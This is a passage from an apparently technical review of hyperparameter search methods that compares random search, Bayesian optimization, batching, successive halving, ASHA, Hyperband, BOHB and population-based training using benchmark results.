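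The organizers ran three open-source packages, TuRBO, Scikit-Optimize and hyperopt, with default settings. Of the 65 teams, 61 beat random search and 23 beat TuRBO.

If a typical random configuration had an error rate of 20% and the best known one had 10%, the average scores above would correspond to error rates of 12.4% for 128 random trials, 11.8% for hyperopt, 11.1% for TuRBO and 10.6% for the winner. The factor of 121 would then amount to a difference of 1.8 percentage points between random search and the winner.

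### Ranks, means and medians

Unlike the other benchmark, Li and colleagues' study compared methods by average rank, which ignores the size of a win. In that study, nearly all the differences in test error between random search and the other methods were under half a percentage point.

*A systematic study comparing hyperparameter optimization engines on tabular data* (Kégl, 2023) shows how far ranks and scores can diverge. BayesOpt, one of the eleven programs compared, beat random search 66% of the time on a rank-based measure of how early a program finds good configurations. But on the same budget, its final models were on average worse than those from random search.

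But ranking can't explain the whole conflict. If 300 Bayesian trials had been as effective as 36,000 random ones on a typical dataset, 600 random trials would not have ranked ahead of them. Either each Bayesian trial was as effective as fewer than about two random ones on most of the 117 datasets, or noise hid the advantage.

The choice between means and medians explains another part of the spread. The winner's factor of 121, based on means, is almost six times TuRBO's 21.5, but their medians are nearly level at 99.2 and 98.9. TuRBO's median is also slightly higher than that of NVIDIA's entry, whose factor is more than four times TuRBO's. NVIDIA's program took half of each round's trials from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize. TuRBO usually did very well alone but got stuck in some runs, especially on decision trees, random forests and a type of linear regression, and adding Scikit-Optimize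 fixed many of those runs. Much of the gap between TuRBO and the winner therefore reflects differences in how often a search fails.

TuRBO and the winner still beat random search when scores are compared by median instead of mean. By median, the distance from a perfect score is 11.3 for random search, 1.1 for TuRBO and 0.8 for the winner. By mean, it is 24.2, 11.1 and 6.5. The organizers calculated random-search equivalents only from the means, so the factor of 121 has no median counterpart.

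### Distance from the optimum and effective dimension

The efficiency factor also depends on how close to the optimum the adaptive search gets. In the challenge, random search's average distance from a perfect score was 24.2. It needed 3.7 times as many trials to cut that distance to 17.6, and 121 times as many to cut it to 6.5. By the n^(−2/d) rule, the factor of 121 corresponds to an effective dimension of about 7.

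The factor of 121 is high for these problems. The organizers' example, a support vector machine classifier, has only three hyperparameters. *Importance-Aware Scheduling for High-Dimensional Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) lists six for decision trees and random forests and eight or nine for small neural networks in Bayesmark, the software behind the challenge. An average over 60 problems gives the most weight to those where random search is still far from the best known score, so the factor describes the hard problems better than the easy ones. It is also a rough estimate, because the organizers pooled 32,768 random trials per problem, enough for only about two independent searches of 15,512 trials.

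The search space for the 117 datasets had a much higher intrinsic dimension, which Jamieson and Talwalkar put at about 15. At d = 15, doubling the number of random trials shrinks the gap by only 9%. The Bayesian methods therefore needed a gap only 9% smaller than that of ordinary random search to match random search with twice the trials, but they ranked below it.

This is compatible with the theory that the advantage of adaptive search grows with the dimension, because the theory concerns the best possible algorithm, and a surrogate fitted to a few hundred trials can't learn much about a 15-dimensional surface. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard Bayesian optimization performed about as well as random search in high-dimensional spaces. In practice, the advantage is probably largest at moderate dimensions, because random search is already good with one or two effective dimensions,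 and the surrogate has too little data with fifteen. The challenge problems fell between these extremes.

Dimension doesn't explain everything, however, because random search at double the budget also held up in Li and colleagues' smaller spaces. With three hyperparameters, it beat the Bayesian methods, but doubling the number of random trials at d = 3 cuts the gap by 37%, which is harder to match than 9%. With six, doubled random search was about level with SMAC and TPE. Li and colleagues also tuned eight hyperparameters of an image network on three datasets, and none of the standard Bayesian methods consistently beat doubled random search. Those searches had budgets of only 50 complete training runs, so the surrogates had little time to become useful.

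### Noise and the choice of test data

In both benchmarks, the programs chose trials by their scores on validation data, which are examples kept out of training. The challenge also used these scores to judge the programs, but Li and colleagues ranked the chosen models on test data that neither the training nor the search had used.

A search that tries many configurations will find some that do well on the validation examples partly by luck. The challenge's scores included these lucky gains, which disappear on new test data. Li and colleagues saw signs of this when the Bayesian methods' lead over *Hyperband*, the method they proposed, was larger on validation data than on test data.

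If a model's true error rate is 10%, its measured error rate on 1,000 validation examples has a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points. Two models tested on the same examples share some of this random variation, but the rest can easily exceed the half-point differences between search methods. A search that needs 121 times fewer trials to reach a given validation score may therefore produce a model that is barely better in practice. The published results don't show how much the challenge factors would shrink on fresh test data.

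### Stronger algorithms

Both benchmarks tested TPE, which the hyperopt package implements. On the 117 datasets, it ranked below random search with twice the budget. In the challenge, one TPE trial was as effective as 3.7 random trials. These results differ mostly because the problems and scoring differed, though the challenge also required rounds of eight. The increase from 3.7 to 21.5 and then to 121 came from better algorithms, since the problems and rules stayed the same.

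TuRBO fits its surrogates to small regions around promising configurations instead of modeling the whole space. Six of the ten best teams built on it. All ten also combined several methods, such as different surrogates or different rules for choosing trials. Huawei's program, HEBO, chose trials that were the best compromises among several such rules.

Part of the improvement may be specific to this kind of problem. During a three-month practice phase, the teams could submit programs and see their scores on another 60 hidden problems. The organizers had randomly split one collection of problems into the practice and final sets, so a program tuned on the first could be expected to work on the second. Most teams kept their gains in the final, which shows that they had learned something general about these models and datasets, but not that the same settings would work for a large language model.

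Kégl's comparison provides a check, because it includes HEBO. It covered five types of model and five datasets, each with 4,500 training examples. Kégl computed every score on a coarse grid in advance, so that thousands of simulated searches could simply look up their results. Each program ran one trial at a time, which gives adaptation its best chance. HEBO and two other programs, Ax and BlendSearch, stood out from the rest, yet the best programs were only two to three times as fast as random search. (Kégl works at the Huawei laboratory that built HEBO.)

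The design of the test explains much of this low figure. The grids held between 63 and 315 configurations, and the largest budget was three times the square root of the grid's size, or 24 to 54 trials. A random search without repeats needs at most as many trials as there are configurations to find the best one, so the efficiency factor at the largest budget can't exceed 2.6 on the smallest grid or about 6 on the largest. With that budget, HEBO closed 74% of the gap between random search and the full grid. With a third of the budget, where the limit was higher, it closed 33%.

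HEBO's factor can thus be 2 or 3 in one benchmark and 121 in another without contradiction. In a small space with a few dozen trials, random search comes close enough to the optimum that no method can beat it by much. The large factors appear in continuous spaces of moderate dimension, with more than a hundred trials and a program that rarely gets stuck. Someone who keeps a package's default settings should expect a smaller factor. In Kégl's test, the default version of Optuna, a popular package, barely beat random search.

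None of these benchmarks separates the value of waiting for results from the value of a good surrogate model, because the random-search baseline uses results only to pick its best trial.

More recent work uses similar tests. *carps* (2025) is a framework for running many optimizers on many benchmarks. *Importance-Aware Scheduling for High-Dimensional Hyperparameter Optimization* again uses Bayesmark, with random search, hyperopt and Scikit-Optimize among its baselines. Its four Bayesmark datasets (breast, digits, iris and wine) are among those the challenge gave its teams for practice. They suit a benchmark because a search takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but results on them are weak evidence about models whose training takes weeks.

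### Knowledge from earlier problems

The challenge organizers hid the hyperparameters' names behind labels such as P1 and P2, so that programs couldn't draw on what had worked for similar models. Afterward they reran all the entries with the real names visible. This allowed warm starting, in which a program recognizes a familiar search space and begins with configurations that did well on other datasets.

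| Team | Factor with names hidden | Factor with names visible |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML.org | 81 | 219 |
| DeepWisdom | below 24 | 114 |
| Huawei Noah's Ark Lab | 121 | 108 |
| NVIDIA RAPIDS.AI | 94 | 80 |
| Tiny, Shiny & Don | 24 | 68 |

With the names visible, AutoML.org moved into first place, and its 128 trials matched 27,977 random ones. Its figure with hidden names includes the correction of a small bug. DeepWisdom rose from outside the top 20 to second place. Huawei and NVIDIA did not benefit from the names, and the drop in their factors gives an idea of how much these figures vary between sets of runs. The other three teams improved by far more than that.

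None of the gains required extra rounds, because the information came from searches already completed on other problems. AutoML.org's gain is more modest when expressed as a score, where warm starting closed about 30% of its remaining distance from a perfect score.

Li and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with random search on 117 datasets. To make the comparison fair, they removed warm starting, which uses prior knowledge, from the framework they used. The framework's developers had found that warm starting improved Bayesian optimization.

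Non-adaptive searches can also use knowledge from earlier problems. Li and colleagues suggest using past results to choose the distribution from which random search draws its trials. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) provides lists of configurations for NAdamW, a method for updating a network's weights. A researcher with enough workers can try every configuration on a list in one round.

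## Experiments that vary the number of rounds

A researcher can measure the value of feedback separately from that of the surrogate model by keeping the same program and the same number of trials and changing only how many trials start together. A set of trials that a program picks together is usually called a batch. A search of 100 trials can run one at a time, in 25 batches of 4, or in 7 batches of up to 16. The difference in quality then comes from the missing feedback and any flaw in how the program fills a batch.

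### Why the obvious batch is a bad one

Expected improvement rates configurations one at a time, so the simplest way to fill a batch is to take the configurations with the highest ratings. In the earlier example, a Gaussian process had seen losses of 3.9, 3.6 and 4.2 at learning rates of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.1. If the program rates ten learning rates per factor of ten, these four come out on top:

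| Learning rate | Predicted loss | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 3.61 | 0.06 | 0.0205 |
| 0.0025 | 3.63 | 0.08 | 0.0217 |
| 0.0032 | 3.65 | 0.10 | 0.0208 |
| 0.0040 | 3.68 | 0.12 | 0.0184 |

All four are within a factor of two of each other. Once the trial at 0.0025 finishes, the standard deviation at 0.0032 drops from 0.10 to about 0.006, whatever the loss turns out to be. The researcher would therefore learn almost nothing from the second trial.

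Joint expected improvement fixes this by rating the whole batch. It is the average amount by which the best trial in the batch beats the best score so far. The trials at 0.0025 and 0.0032 have expected improvements of 0.022 and 0.021 separately but only 0.023 together, because if one turns out well, so does the other. Suppose the search also covers weight decay, and a configuration with a very different weight decay has a predicted loss of 3.68, a standard deviation of 0.10 and no correlation with the trial at 0.0025. Its expected improvement alone is only 0.012, but pairing it with the trial at 0.0025 raises the joint expected improvement from 0.022 to 0.031.

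Joint expected improvement is hard to calculate for more than a few trials. Wang, Clark, Liu and Frazier estimate it by simulation in *Parallel Bayesian Global Optimization of Expensive Functions*. Their program draws 1,000 possible sets of results from the surrogate, calculates how a small shift in each configuration would change the average improvement, and moves the whole batch in the direction that increases it most. It repeats this from many starting batches and keeps the best final batch.

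Methods that need less computation fill the batch one trial at a time and make up a result for each pick before choosing the next. The Kriging believer (Kriging is an older name for Gaussian process prediction) enters the surrogate's own prediction as if it were a measured score. This leaves the predictions unchanged but shrinks the standard deviations near the pick, so nearby points lose most of their expected improvement. The constant liar enters the same made-up score for every pick. If that score is the best so far, the surrogate still predicts good scores near the pick, and the batch stays fairly close together. If it is the worst so far, the next pick tends to be farther away. A mixed version builds both batches and keeps the one with the higher joint expected improvement.

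On four test functions with two to six dimensions, Wang, Clark, Liu and Frazier found consistently better solutions when they chose batches with joint expected improvement than with the mixed constant liar. A study that chooses its batches poorly will therefore overstate the value of feedback.

Thompson sampling draws a random surface that is consistent with the trials so far and runs the configuration at the surface's lowest point. For a batch of eight, it draws eight surfaces. These differ most where the surrogate is uncertain, which spreads the trials out without the need for made-up results. *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) points out that the same procedure works unchanged for one trial at a time, for batches and for asynchronous search.

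Kandasamy and colleagues proved in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* that spreading n trials over several workers is essentially as good as running all n in sequence. This result is the strongest theoretical support for batches, but it compares only parallel and sequential Thompson sampling, so a different sequential method could still do better than both.

### Waiting for the whole batch

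A synchronous search waits for every trial in a batch to finish before it picks the next batch. An asynchronous search doesn't wait, and treats trials still running much like earlier picks in the same batch. Joint expected improvement, for example, holds the running configurations fixed and averages over their unknown results.

Each trial in the asynchronous search starts with slightly fewer known results than in a synchronous one. In a 64-trial search with eight workers and staggered finishing times, a trial starts with 24.9 results known on average, compared with 28 for eight synchronous rounds and 31.5 for one trial at a time. But if training times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, a synchronous round takes 2.7 hours on average because it waits for the slowest of its eight trials, so the asynchronous search completes about 2.7 times as many trials in the same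 time. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization Using Satisficing Thompson Sampling for Time-Sensitive Black-Box Optimization* (2023) discusses the same two effects and predicts that asynchronous search will perform better, especially when running times vary a lot.

Comparisons at equal time can't reveal the value of feedback, because the parallel search also gets more trials. In Egele's tutorial for the DeepHyper software, *From Sequential to Massively-Parallel Bayesian Optimization*, a search with one worker and a search with 100 workers each ran for one minute on a five-dimensional test function whose minimum is 0. The single worker finished 28 trials, and the lowest value it found was 18.7. The search with 100 workers found a value of 16.8 within its first 26 finished trials, all of which had started before any result was known.

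### What larger batches cost

In *tidyHEBO*, Zhukov, Shaburova and Antonets (2026) varied the batch size in a rebuilt version of HEBO, the program that won the Black-Box Optimization Challenge. They used 19 tasks from Olympus, a suite of simulated experiments in chemistry and materials science. They repeated each 100-trial search 30 times per task.

They rescale the scores on each task so that the worst is about 0 and the best about 1. The regret after each trial is 1 minus the best score so far, and their measure is the area under the regret curve over all 100 trials. The earlier the search finds a good configuration, the smaller the area. When trials ran one at a time, the median area across tasks was 7.49, which corresponds to an average regret of about 0.076.

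| Largest batch allowed | Fewest possible rounds (approximate) | Search cost of a typical run | Search cost of the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 25 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 13 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 7 | 1.34 | 1.25 |

The last two columns are medians across tasks, relative to running one trial at a time. The program can return fewer trials than the cap, so the second column gives only the largest possible reduction in rounds. Zhukov and colleagues plot the actual reduction for each task but don't report the numbers.

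On the median task, a ratio of 1.34 would raise the average regret from 0.076 to 0.10. The ratio also gives a rough idea of how many extra trials the batches need. If batching makes every score take 1.34 times as many trials to reach, and the search has nearly converged by trial 100, then the area under the regret curve also grows by a factor of 1.34. If the search is still far from the optimum at that point, the area grows by less, so the ratio understates the extra trials needed. Assuming even slowing and near convergence, full batches of 16 would need about a third more trials but finish 12 times sooner, while batches of 4 would need 10% more trials and finish 3.6 times sooner.

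Small differences in the table are probably noise. For example, batches of up to 4 did slightly better than batches of up to 2 in the worst tenth of runs. The program fills each batch with configurations that are good compromises among three rules for choosing a trial, and a method that accounted for the overlap between trials might lose less from batching.

The larger problem is that none of the Olympus tasks involves tuning a neural network. Zhukov and colleagues did test HEBO on Bayesmark, the set of hyperparameter problems the challenge was based on, but only one trial at a time. It scored 93.3 with 100 trials, almost the same as its 93.5 in the challenge, which had 16 rounds of 8. The two sets of scores aren't comparable enough to show that batches of 8 do as well as single trials in hyperparameter search, because random search scored 86.7 in the new test and 75.8 in the challenge.

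*Think Global and Act Local* (Wan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) tested batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 with the same total number of trials. Its program, Casmopolitan, handles both numerical settings and choices from a list, such as the type of optimizer. The test problems were a simulation of pest control with 25 five-way choices and an artificial function with 50 yes-or-no settings and three numerical ones. With the Kriging believer filling the batches, larger batches cut the running time almost in proportion to their size. Their results were nearly as good until the end of the search, when they did slightly worse. Even with batches of 8, Casmopolitan beat the competing programs running one trial at a time, so the choice of program mattered more on these problems than the number of rounds.

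Ascia, Raponi and colleagues (2025) tested the largest batches, in *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*. Their program, FuRBO, searches for good solutions that also satisfy a set of constraints. On a ten-dimensional test function with 24 constraints, they compared single trials with batches of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, chosen by Thompson sampling. Their main experiments allowed 300 trials, which batches of 50 would use up in only six or seven rounds. Single trials made the fastest progress per trial, and larger batches were generally slower, but Ascia and colleagues describe the final results with batches of 50 as competitive.

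They also report that batches of 50 ran about 20 times faster than single trials. The program saves this time in choosing trials, because it refits its surrogates only once per batch. The figure doesn't include the time that running trials in parallel would save. Their software lists each batch from worst to best, which makes progress in the middle of a batch look slower than it is and may explain some of the apparent disadvantage of large batches.

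All of this evidence comes from test functions and simulations. On those problems, batches of up to 4 worsened results only slightly for tidyHEBO and Casmopolitan, the only two programs tested with batches that small. Batches of 8 also worsened Casmopolitan's results only slightly, but they raised tidyHEBO's median search cost by a quarter.

Extra hardware can also speed up each trial instead of running more trials at once. Wang, Clark, Liu and Frazier suggest choosing the split that maximizes the product of the two speedups. The rough speedups above are 11.9 for batches of 16 and 6.4 for batches of 8. With 16 chips, running eight trials on two chips each is therefore faster than running sixteen on one chip each if two chips train a model more than 1.87 times as fast as one. So a team can have good reasons to keep its batches small even with plenty of hardware.

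### Whether feedback matters more early or late

Wang, Clark, Liu and Frazier also suggest varying the batch size during the search. Early on, the program spreads its trials across the whole space whatever the latest results are, so large batches should lose little. Later, it concentrates on a small region where each result can redirect the next trial, so waiting for results helps more. A search of 64 trials might then use rounds of 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1. They offer this as an intuition and leave the testing to future work. Wan and colleagues saw a small deficit at the end of their searches, which is consistent with this intuition, but they kept the batch size constant within each search.

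Azimi, Jalali and Fern (2011), in *Dynamic Batch Bayesian Optimization*, let the program set the size of each batch, and found the opposite pattern. Their method tries to add a trial to the batch only if a sequential search would probably have run it next anyway. It works as follows, for a problem where higher scores are better:

1. Pick the configuration with the highest expected improvement.
2. Pretend that this trial returned the highest possible score, which makes its neighbors look as attractive as they could be.
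3. Find the configuration that now has the highest expected improvement, and calculate how much the real results of the batch so far would change its predicted score on average.
4. If the change is below a fixed threshold, add the configuration to the batch and repeat from step 2. Otherwise, run the batch.

The experiments allowed up to five trials per batch and covered eight problems with two to six dimensions, with 20 or 60 trials on each. The final scores stayed close to those of sequential search, but the method saved only 2% to 16% of the rounds, compared with the 80% that batches of five throughout would have saved. A less cautious version, which assumed that each trial beat the best score so far by 10%, saved 11% to 18%.

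These savings are small compared with what fixed batches achieve with little loss. Most steps of a sequential search depend on the previous result, because a different result could change the next trial. But a batch method can often pick an almost equally useful trial without that result. Counting these dependent steps can therefore greatly overstate how much a search would lose by running them in parallel.

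In longer runs on the two- and three-dimensional problems, the method usually ran more than one trial at a time after the first 20, and usually reached the maximum of five as the total approached 60. It did so because the surrogate becomes more certain as trials accumulate, so each new result changes its predictions less. But Azimi and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, and the differences that matter also get smaller as the search approaches the optimum. On one two-dimensional function, the threshold was 0.02 and the final gap to the optimum was only 0.005, so a result could have changed the predictions by several times the remaining gap and still counted as unimportant.

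The theoretical schedules with about log log T rounds also use larger rounds later, but mainly because they are designed to keep cumulative regret low. None of these studies compares large-then-small batches with small-then-large ones using the same number of rounds and trials, so the best order remains uncertain.

### From several rounds to one

Even the largest batches in these experiments left at least about six rounds, so the surrogate had results to fit after the first. In a single-round search it has none when the trials are chosen, so every method for filling a batch can only spread trials over the space. The performance lost by going from 100 rounds to 7 therefore can't be used to predict the performance lost by going from 7 to 1.

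Random search gives a rough idea of that cost, since it can run in one round. Zhukov and colleagues included it when they compared several programs, running one trial at a time, on two six-dimensional test functions. These are the median search costs:

| Program | Ackley function | Hartmann function |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 85.2 | 51.3 |
| HEBO | 78.7 | 14.2 |
| tidyHEBO | 25.5 | 18.0 |

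On the Hartmann function, random search needed 3.6 times the budget of HEBO and 2.9 times that of tidyHEBO. Both ratios are far above the 1.34 for batches of up to 16 on the Olympus tasks, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. On the Ackley function, which has many local dips around one narrow basin, the ratio was 3.3 for tidyHEBO but only 1.08 for HEBO. HEBO therefore did little better there than random search, which could have run all its trials at once, even though HEBO received the result of every trial before choosing the next.

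## Search that adapts during training: successive halving and population-based training

In the batch experiments, each extra round took at least as long as a full trial. Successive halving and population-based training use scores from partly trained models, so they can fit many rounds of feedback into about the time of one training run.

### Successive halving step by step

Jamieson and Talwalkar trace their work on early stopping to a colleague, Evan Sparks, who noticed that the loss early in training predicted final performance surprisingly well. Sparks had written a program that discarded half the configurations at regular intervals. The program reminded Jamieson of successive halving, an algorithm from bandit theory.

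*A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates successive halving with nine configurations and a reduction factor of 3, so each stage, which the paper calls a rung, keeps the best third. In this example, one unit of training is a ninth of a full run.

| Rung | Configurations | Units of training for each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
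| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The search uses 27 units, or three full runs, while training all nine configurations to the end would take 81. The 27 units assume that training restarts from scratch at each rung. If the program saves the partly trained models and resumes them, the search uses only 21 units.

On nine workers, the rungs take 1, 3 and 9 units of time if each one restarts training from scratch, which adds up to 13/9 of a full run. If the rungs resume from saved models, the search takes exactly one full run. Adding more rungs at the bottom lengthens a search with restarts only slightly, because each new rung is a third as long as the one above it. With a reduction factor of 3, the total never exceeds 1.5 full runs, however many rungs there are.

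As in the earlier example with sixteen configurations, the compute saved can go toward a wider search. Li and colleagues' own software uses a reduction factor of 4 and up to five rungs, so the first cut can come after 1/256 of a full run. At that setting, 256 configurations use as much compute as five full runs. The best of five random configurations typically ranks in the top 13% of the search space, and the best of 256 in the top 0.3%. The full benefit depends on never discarding the best configuration.

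### The theorem

Jamieson and Talwalkar proved how much training successive halving needs to find the best of n configurations, numbered here from best to worst by final loss. As training goes on, each configuration's loss approaches its final value. If two final losses differ by 0.2, the partial losses are certain to be in the right order once each is within 0.1 of its final value. Let t_i be the amount of training after which every configuration's loss differs from its final value by at most half the gap between the final losses of configuration i and the best configuration.

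A simple alternative is to give every configuration the same amount of training. The runner-up is the hardest to tell from the best, so all n configurations need t₂ units. These are the two budgets:

successive halving: 2⌈log₂ n⌉ × (n + t₂ + t₃ + … + t_n)

equal training: n × t₂

The first budget is always enough for successive halving. Equal training fails on some sets of loss curves if it gets anything less than the second. Successive halving has the advantage because its budget adds up the training each configuration needs according to its own difficulty (apart from the logarithmic factor), while equal training gives all n configurations as much training as the hardest comparison needs. A configuration with a terrible learning rate, for example, is easy to rule out, so it doesn't need as much training as the runner-up.

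Jamieson and Talwalkar work through a case in which the configurations' final losses are evenly spaced and the gap between each configuration's current and final loss shrinks roughly as 1/t, where t is the amount of training so far. For n configurations, the training budget is proportional to 4n log₂ n for successive halving and n² for uniform allocation, which trains every configuration equally. With 16 configurations the two budgets are equal, so the theorem guarantees no saving. Successive halving needs an eighth as much training with 256 configurations, and about a twenty-sixth as much with 1,024.

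Successive halving doesn't require knowing how fast the losses converge, which nobody knows in practice. This uncertainty limits what any method can guarantee, because a configuration that looks poor could always improve later. Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that even when the budget is too small to find the best configuration, the guaranteed quality of the result is within logarithmic factors of the guarantee for training all configurations equally.

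In their experiments with 100 configurations of a kernel classifier, successive halving reached the same low error more than ten times faster than training every configuration equally. In a task of predicting film ratings, with 64 configurations, equal training took two to eight times as long as successive halving.

### Hyperband: when to make the first cut

Someone who uses successive halving has to decide how long to train before the first cut. If the cut comes too early, the best configuration may not have pulled ahead yet. If it comes too late, most of the compute goes to poor configurations. *Hyperband*, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, avoids the choice by running several versions, called brackets. With a maximum of 81 units per configuration and a reduction factor of 3, there are five brackets:

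| Configurations at each rung | Units of training before the first cut |
|---|---|
| 81 → 27 → 9 → 3 → 1 | 1 |
| 27 → 9 → 3 → 1 | 3 |
| 9 → 3 → 1 | 9 |
| 6 → 2 | 27 |
| 5 | No cut |

The last bracket is ordinary random search. Each bracket uses about as much compute as five full runs, so the whole set uses roughly five times as much as the best bracket alone would have. The brackets don't depend on one another, so they can all run at once.

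In the *Hyperband* study, Li and colleagues first tested these brackets on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The bracket that started with 27 configurations did best, and Hyperband did nearly as well. They then tuned the image network described earlier, on which standard Bayesian optimization hadn't consistently beaten random search given twice as many trials. Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search across the three datasets. Its first result took a budget of five full runs and was often competitive with the other methods' results after fifty.

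On photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian methods were competitive with Hyperband, and a version of SMAC with early stopping beat it. Hyperband's cautious brackets were also unnecessary in these experiments. Repeating only the most aggressive bracket worked far better than every other method on two of the datasets and nearly tied for first on the third.

### Promotion without waiting

Successive halving uses a cluster poorly if every rung must finish before the next starts. In the example with nine configurations and nine workers, six workers are idle during the second rung and eight during the third. The search uses only 27 of the 117 available units of worker time. Slow trials add to the idle time, as they do in synchronous batches.

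Asynchronous successive halving, or ASHA, removes the waiting. Whenever a worker becomes free, the program does the following:

1. Look through the rungs from the top down for a configuration that ranks in the best third of the results so far on its rung and hasn't moved up yet.
2. If there is one, promote it to the next rung and train it there.
3. If there is none, start a new random configuration on the bottom rung.

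ASHA can make its first promotion after only three results. If the next few configurations turn out to be better, that promotion was a mistake. Li and colleagues estimate that about √n of the n configurations on the bottom rung are promoted wrongly. That would be about 10 of 33 promotions with 100 configurations, but only about 100 of 3,333 with 10,000. Promoting configurations before all the results are in therefore does little harm in a large search. In their single-worker comparison, ASHA did about as well as ordinary successive halving.

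With nine workers, ASHA can return a fully trained configuration in 13/9 of the time one full training run takes, or in exactly that time if it resumes saved models. Nine workers running at exactly the same speed could do the same even if they waited for each other at every rung. ASHA's advantage is that it keeps all nine busy and doesn't let one slow trial hold up the others.

The later rungs contain few trials, so spare chips can also speed up each trial. Li and colleagues estimate that an image network that takes 24 days to train on one chip can use up to 16 chips at 75% efficiency or better. At 75% efficiency, training on 16 chips would take two days.

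### ASHA on 25 and 500 workers

Li and colleagues tested ASHA on two search spaces for networks that classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. On the easier one, a single worker took nearly 400 minutes to find a configuration with an error rate below 21%, and 25 workers took about 40 minutes. The speedup was only tenfold because the single worker needed just a few hundred configurations, while the 25 workers tried more than 1,000 in just over 40 minutes. A 25-fold speedup would also have required finding a configuration in 16 minutes, when one full training run took about 40.

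In the harder space, which had ten hyperparameters including the number of layers, the time to get below a 23% error rate fell from about 700 minutes to under 25, roughly in proportion to the number of workers. A full run averaged 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 27, so some good configurations could finish well before the average.

In the largest experiment, 500 workers tuned nine hyperparameters of an LSTM, an older kind of language model. ASHA found good configurations within the time that one full training run takes. Its best model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 76.6, compared with 78.4 for a similar published model. ASHA also reached a perplexity below 80 about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's tuning service.

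Much of that lead probably comes from the number of configurations ASHA tries. In the time one full training run takes, 500 workers can complete about 500 trials or put about 8,000 configurations through ASHA's rungs. Vizier's default method uses past scores to choose new trials, but almost none of its first 500 trials could have benefited from a finished one. It had gone through only about three rounds of trials by the time it reached the target.

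Two features of the test put Vizier at a disadvantage. Some configurations had perplexities orders of magnitude above average, which distorted Vizier's model even after Li and colleagues capped the scores at 1,000. They also ran Vizier without its early-stopping rule because of a bug. They say elsewhere that early stopping usually makes Vizier about three times faster, so a working version might have closed the gap.

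### Adding a surrogate model

Successive halving and Hyperband draw their configurations at random, so earlier results don't guide sampling toward better parts of the search space. *BOHB* (Falkner, Klein and Hutter, 2018) combines Hyperband with Bayesian optimization. It keeps Hyperband's brackets but fills them with configurations from a surrogate model similar to TPE. It fits this model to results from the longest training time with enough trials, so full runs gradually replace the less reliable early scores. It still draws a fixed share of configurations at random.

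Falkner and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets, tuning six hyperparameters of a simple neural network. To save compute, they replaced real training with a statistical model of earlier training results. Hyperband started about three times as fast as random search, but its lead shrank with large budgets, and Bayesian optimization on full runs found better configurations. BOHB started as fast as Hyperband and reached Hyperband's final score 100 times sooner. Adding a surrogate improved Hyperband about as much as it improved random search, which suggests that the two kinds of adaptation are largely complementary.

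BOHB also runs well in parallel, though with diminishing returns. On one dataset, going from 1 worker to 32 cut the time to a near-optimal result from about 2,000 seconds to 130, a 15-fold speedup. Two or four workers gave nearly proportional speedups.

In the ASHA experiments, Li and colleagues found much less benefit from BOHB's surrogate model. With 25 workers on the easier CIFAR-10 space, ASHA found a good configuration 1.5 times as fast as BOHB, although BOHB's final configuration was slightly better. On the harder space, BOHB did worse than even ordinary successive halving, because the surrogate steered the search toward large networks that took longer to train. In a search for network designs with 16 workers, ASHA's image networks averaged 3.24% error, against 3.36% for BOHB and 3.42% for successive halving.

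These results are compatible. BOHB's factor of 100 comes from long searches that got close to the optimum, where random configurations rarely improve on the best one so far. ASHA's advantages come mostly from finding a good configuration quickly and not waiting for slow trials. Jamieson and Talwalkar, long skeptical of Bayesian optimization, now say that BOHB works very well in practice.

Kumar, Dahl and colleagues (2018), in *Parallel Architecture and Hyperparameter Search via Successive Halving and Classification*, halved the search space instead of the set of running trials. After each round, their method trains a classifier to separate the better half of the trials from the worse half. It then tries a new configuration only if every classifier so far places it in the better half. With 16 rounds of 100 trials on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, the method reached 71.7% accuracy.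 Random search reached 69.2%, and doubling its number of trials didn't help.

Their method takes as long as 16 consecutive training runs, but it gives a rough idea of what a few rounds between full trials can achieve. On a six-dimensional test function where lower is better, 200 random trials reached −2.23, their method reached −2.81 in 20 rounds of 10, and a Bayesian program running all 200 trials one at a time reached −3.13. The 20 rounds gave about two-thirds of the Bayesian program's improvement over random search. On a two-dimensional function, they gave more than 90% of it.

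### Population-based training

Successive halving decides which configurations deserve more training, but each configuration stays the same throughout. Population-based training, or PBT, also changes the hyperparameters during the run. It starts like random search, with a population of models that train in parallel under different hyperparameters. In one common version, each model then goes through the following steps at regular intervals:

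1. Measure the model's current score and rank it against the others.
2. If it is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random model from the top 20%.
3. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and continue training.

Suppose a model with a learning rate of 0.001 falls into the bottom group and copies the weights of one with a learning rate of 0.0005. It might then continue training from those weights at 0.0004. By the end, the best model's weights have been trained at a series of learning rates, so the search has found a schedule for changing the hyperparameters during training instead of one fixed setting.

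PBT can fit many rounds of feedback into one run. In their translation experiment, Jaderberg and colleagues trained each model for 400,000 steps and allowed copying every 2,000, giving about 200 rounds. Bayesian optimization would need about 200 consecutive training runs to get the same number.

They tested PBT on games, machine translation and image generation:

| Task | Population | Measure | Baseline | PBT |
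|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | 40 | Percent of human score | 93 | 106 |
| Atari, 4 games | 80 | Percent of human score | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | 30 | Percent of human score | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation | 32 | BLEU | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation | 45 | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

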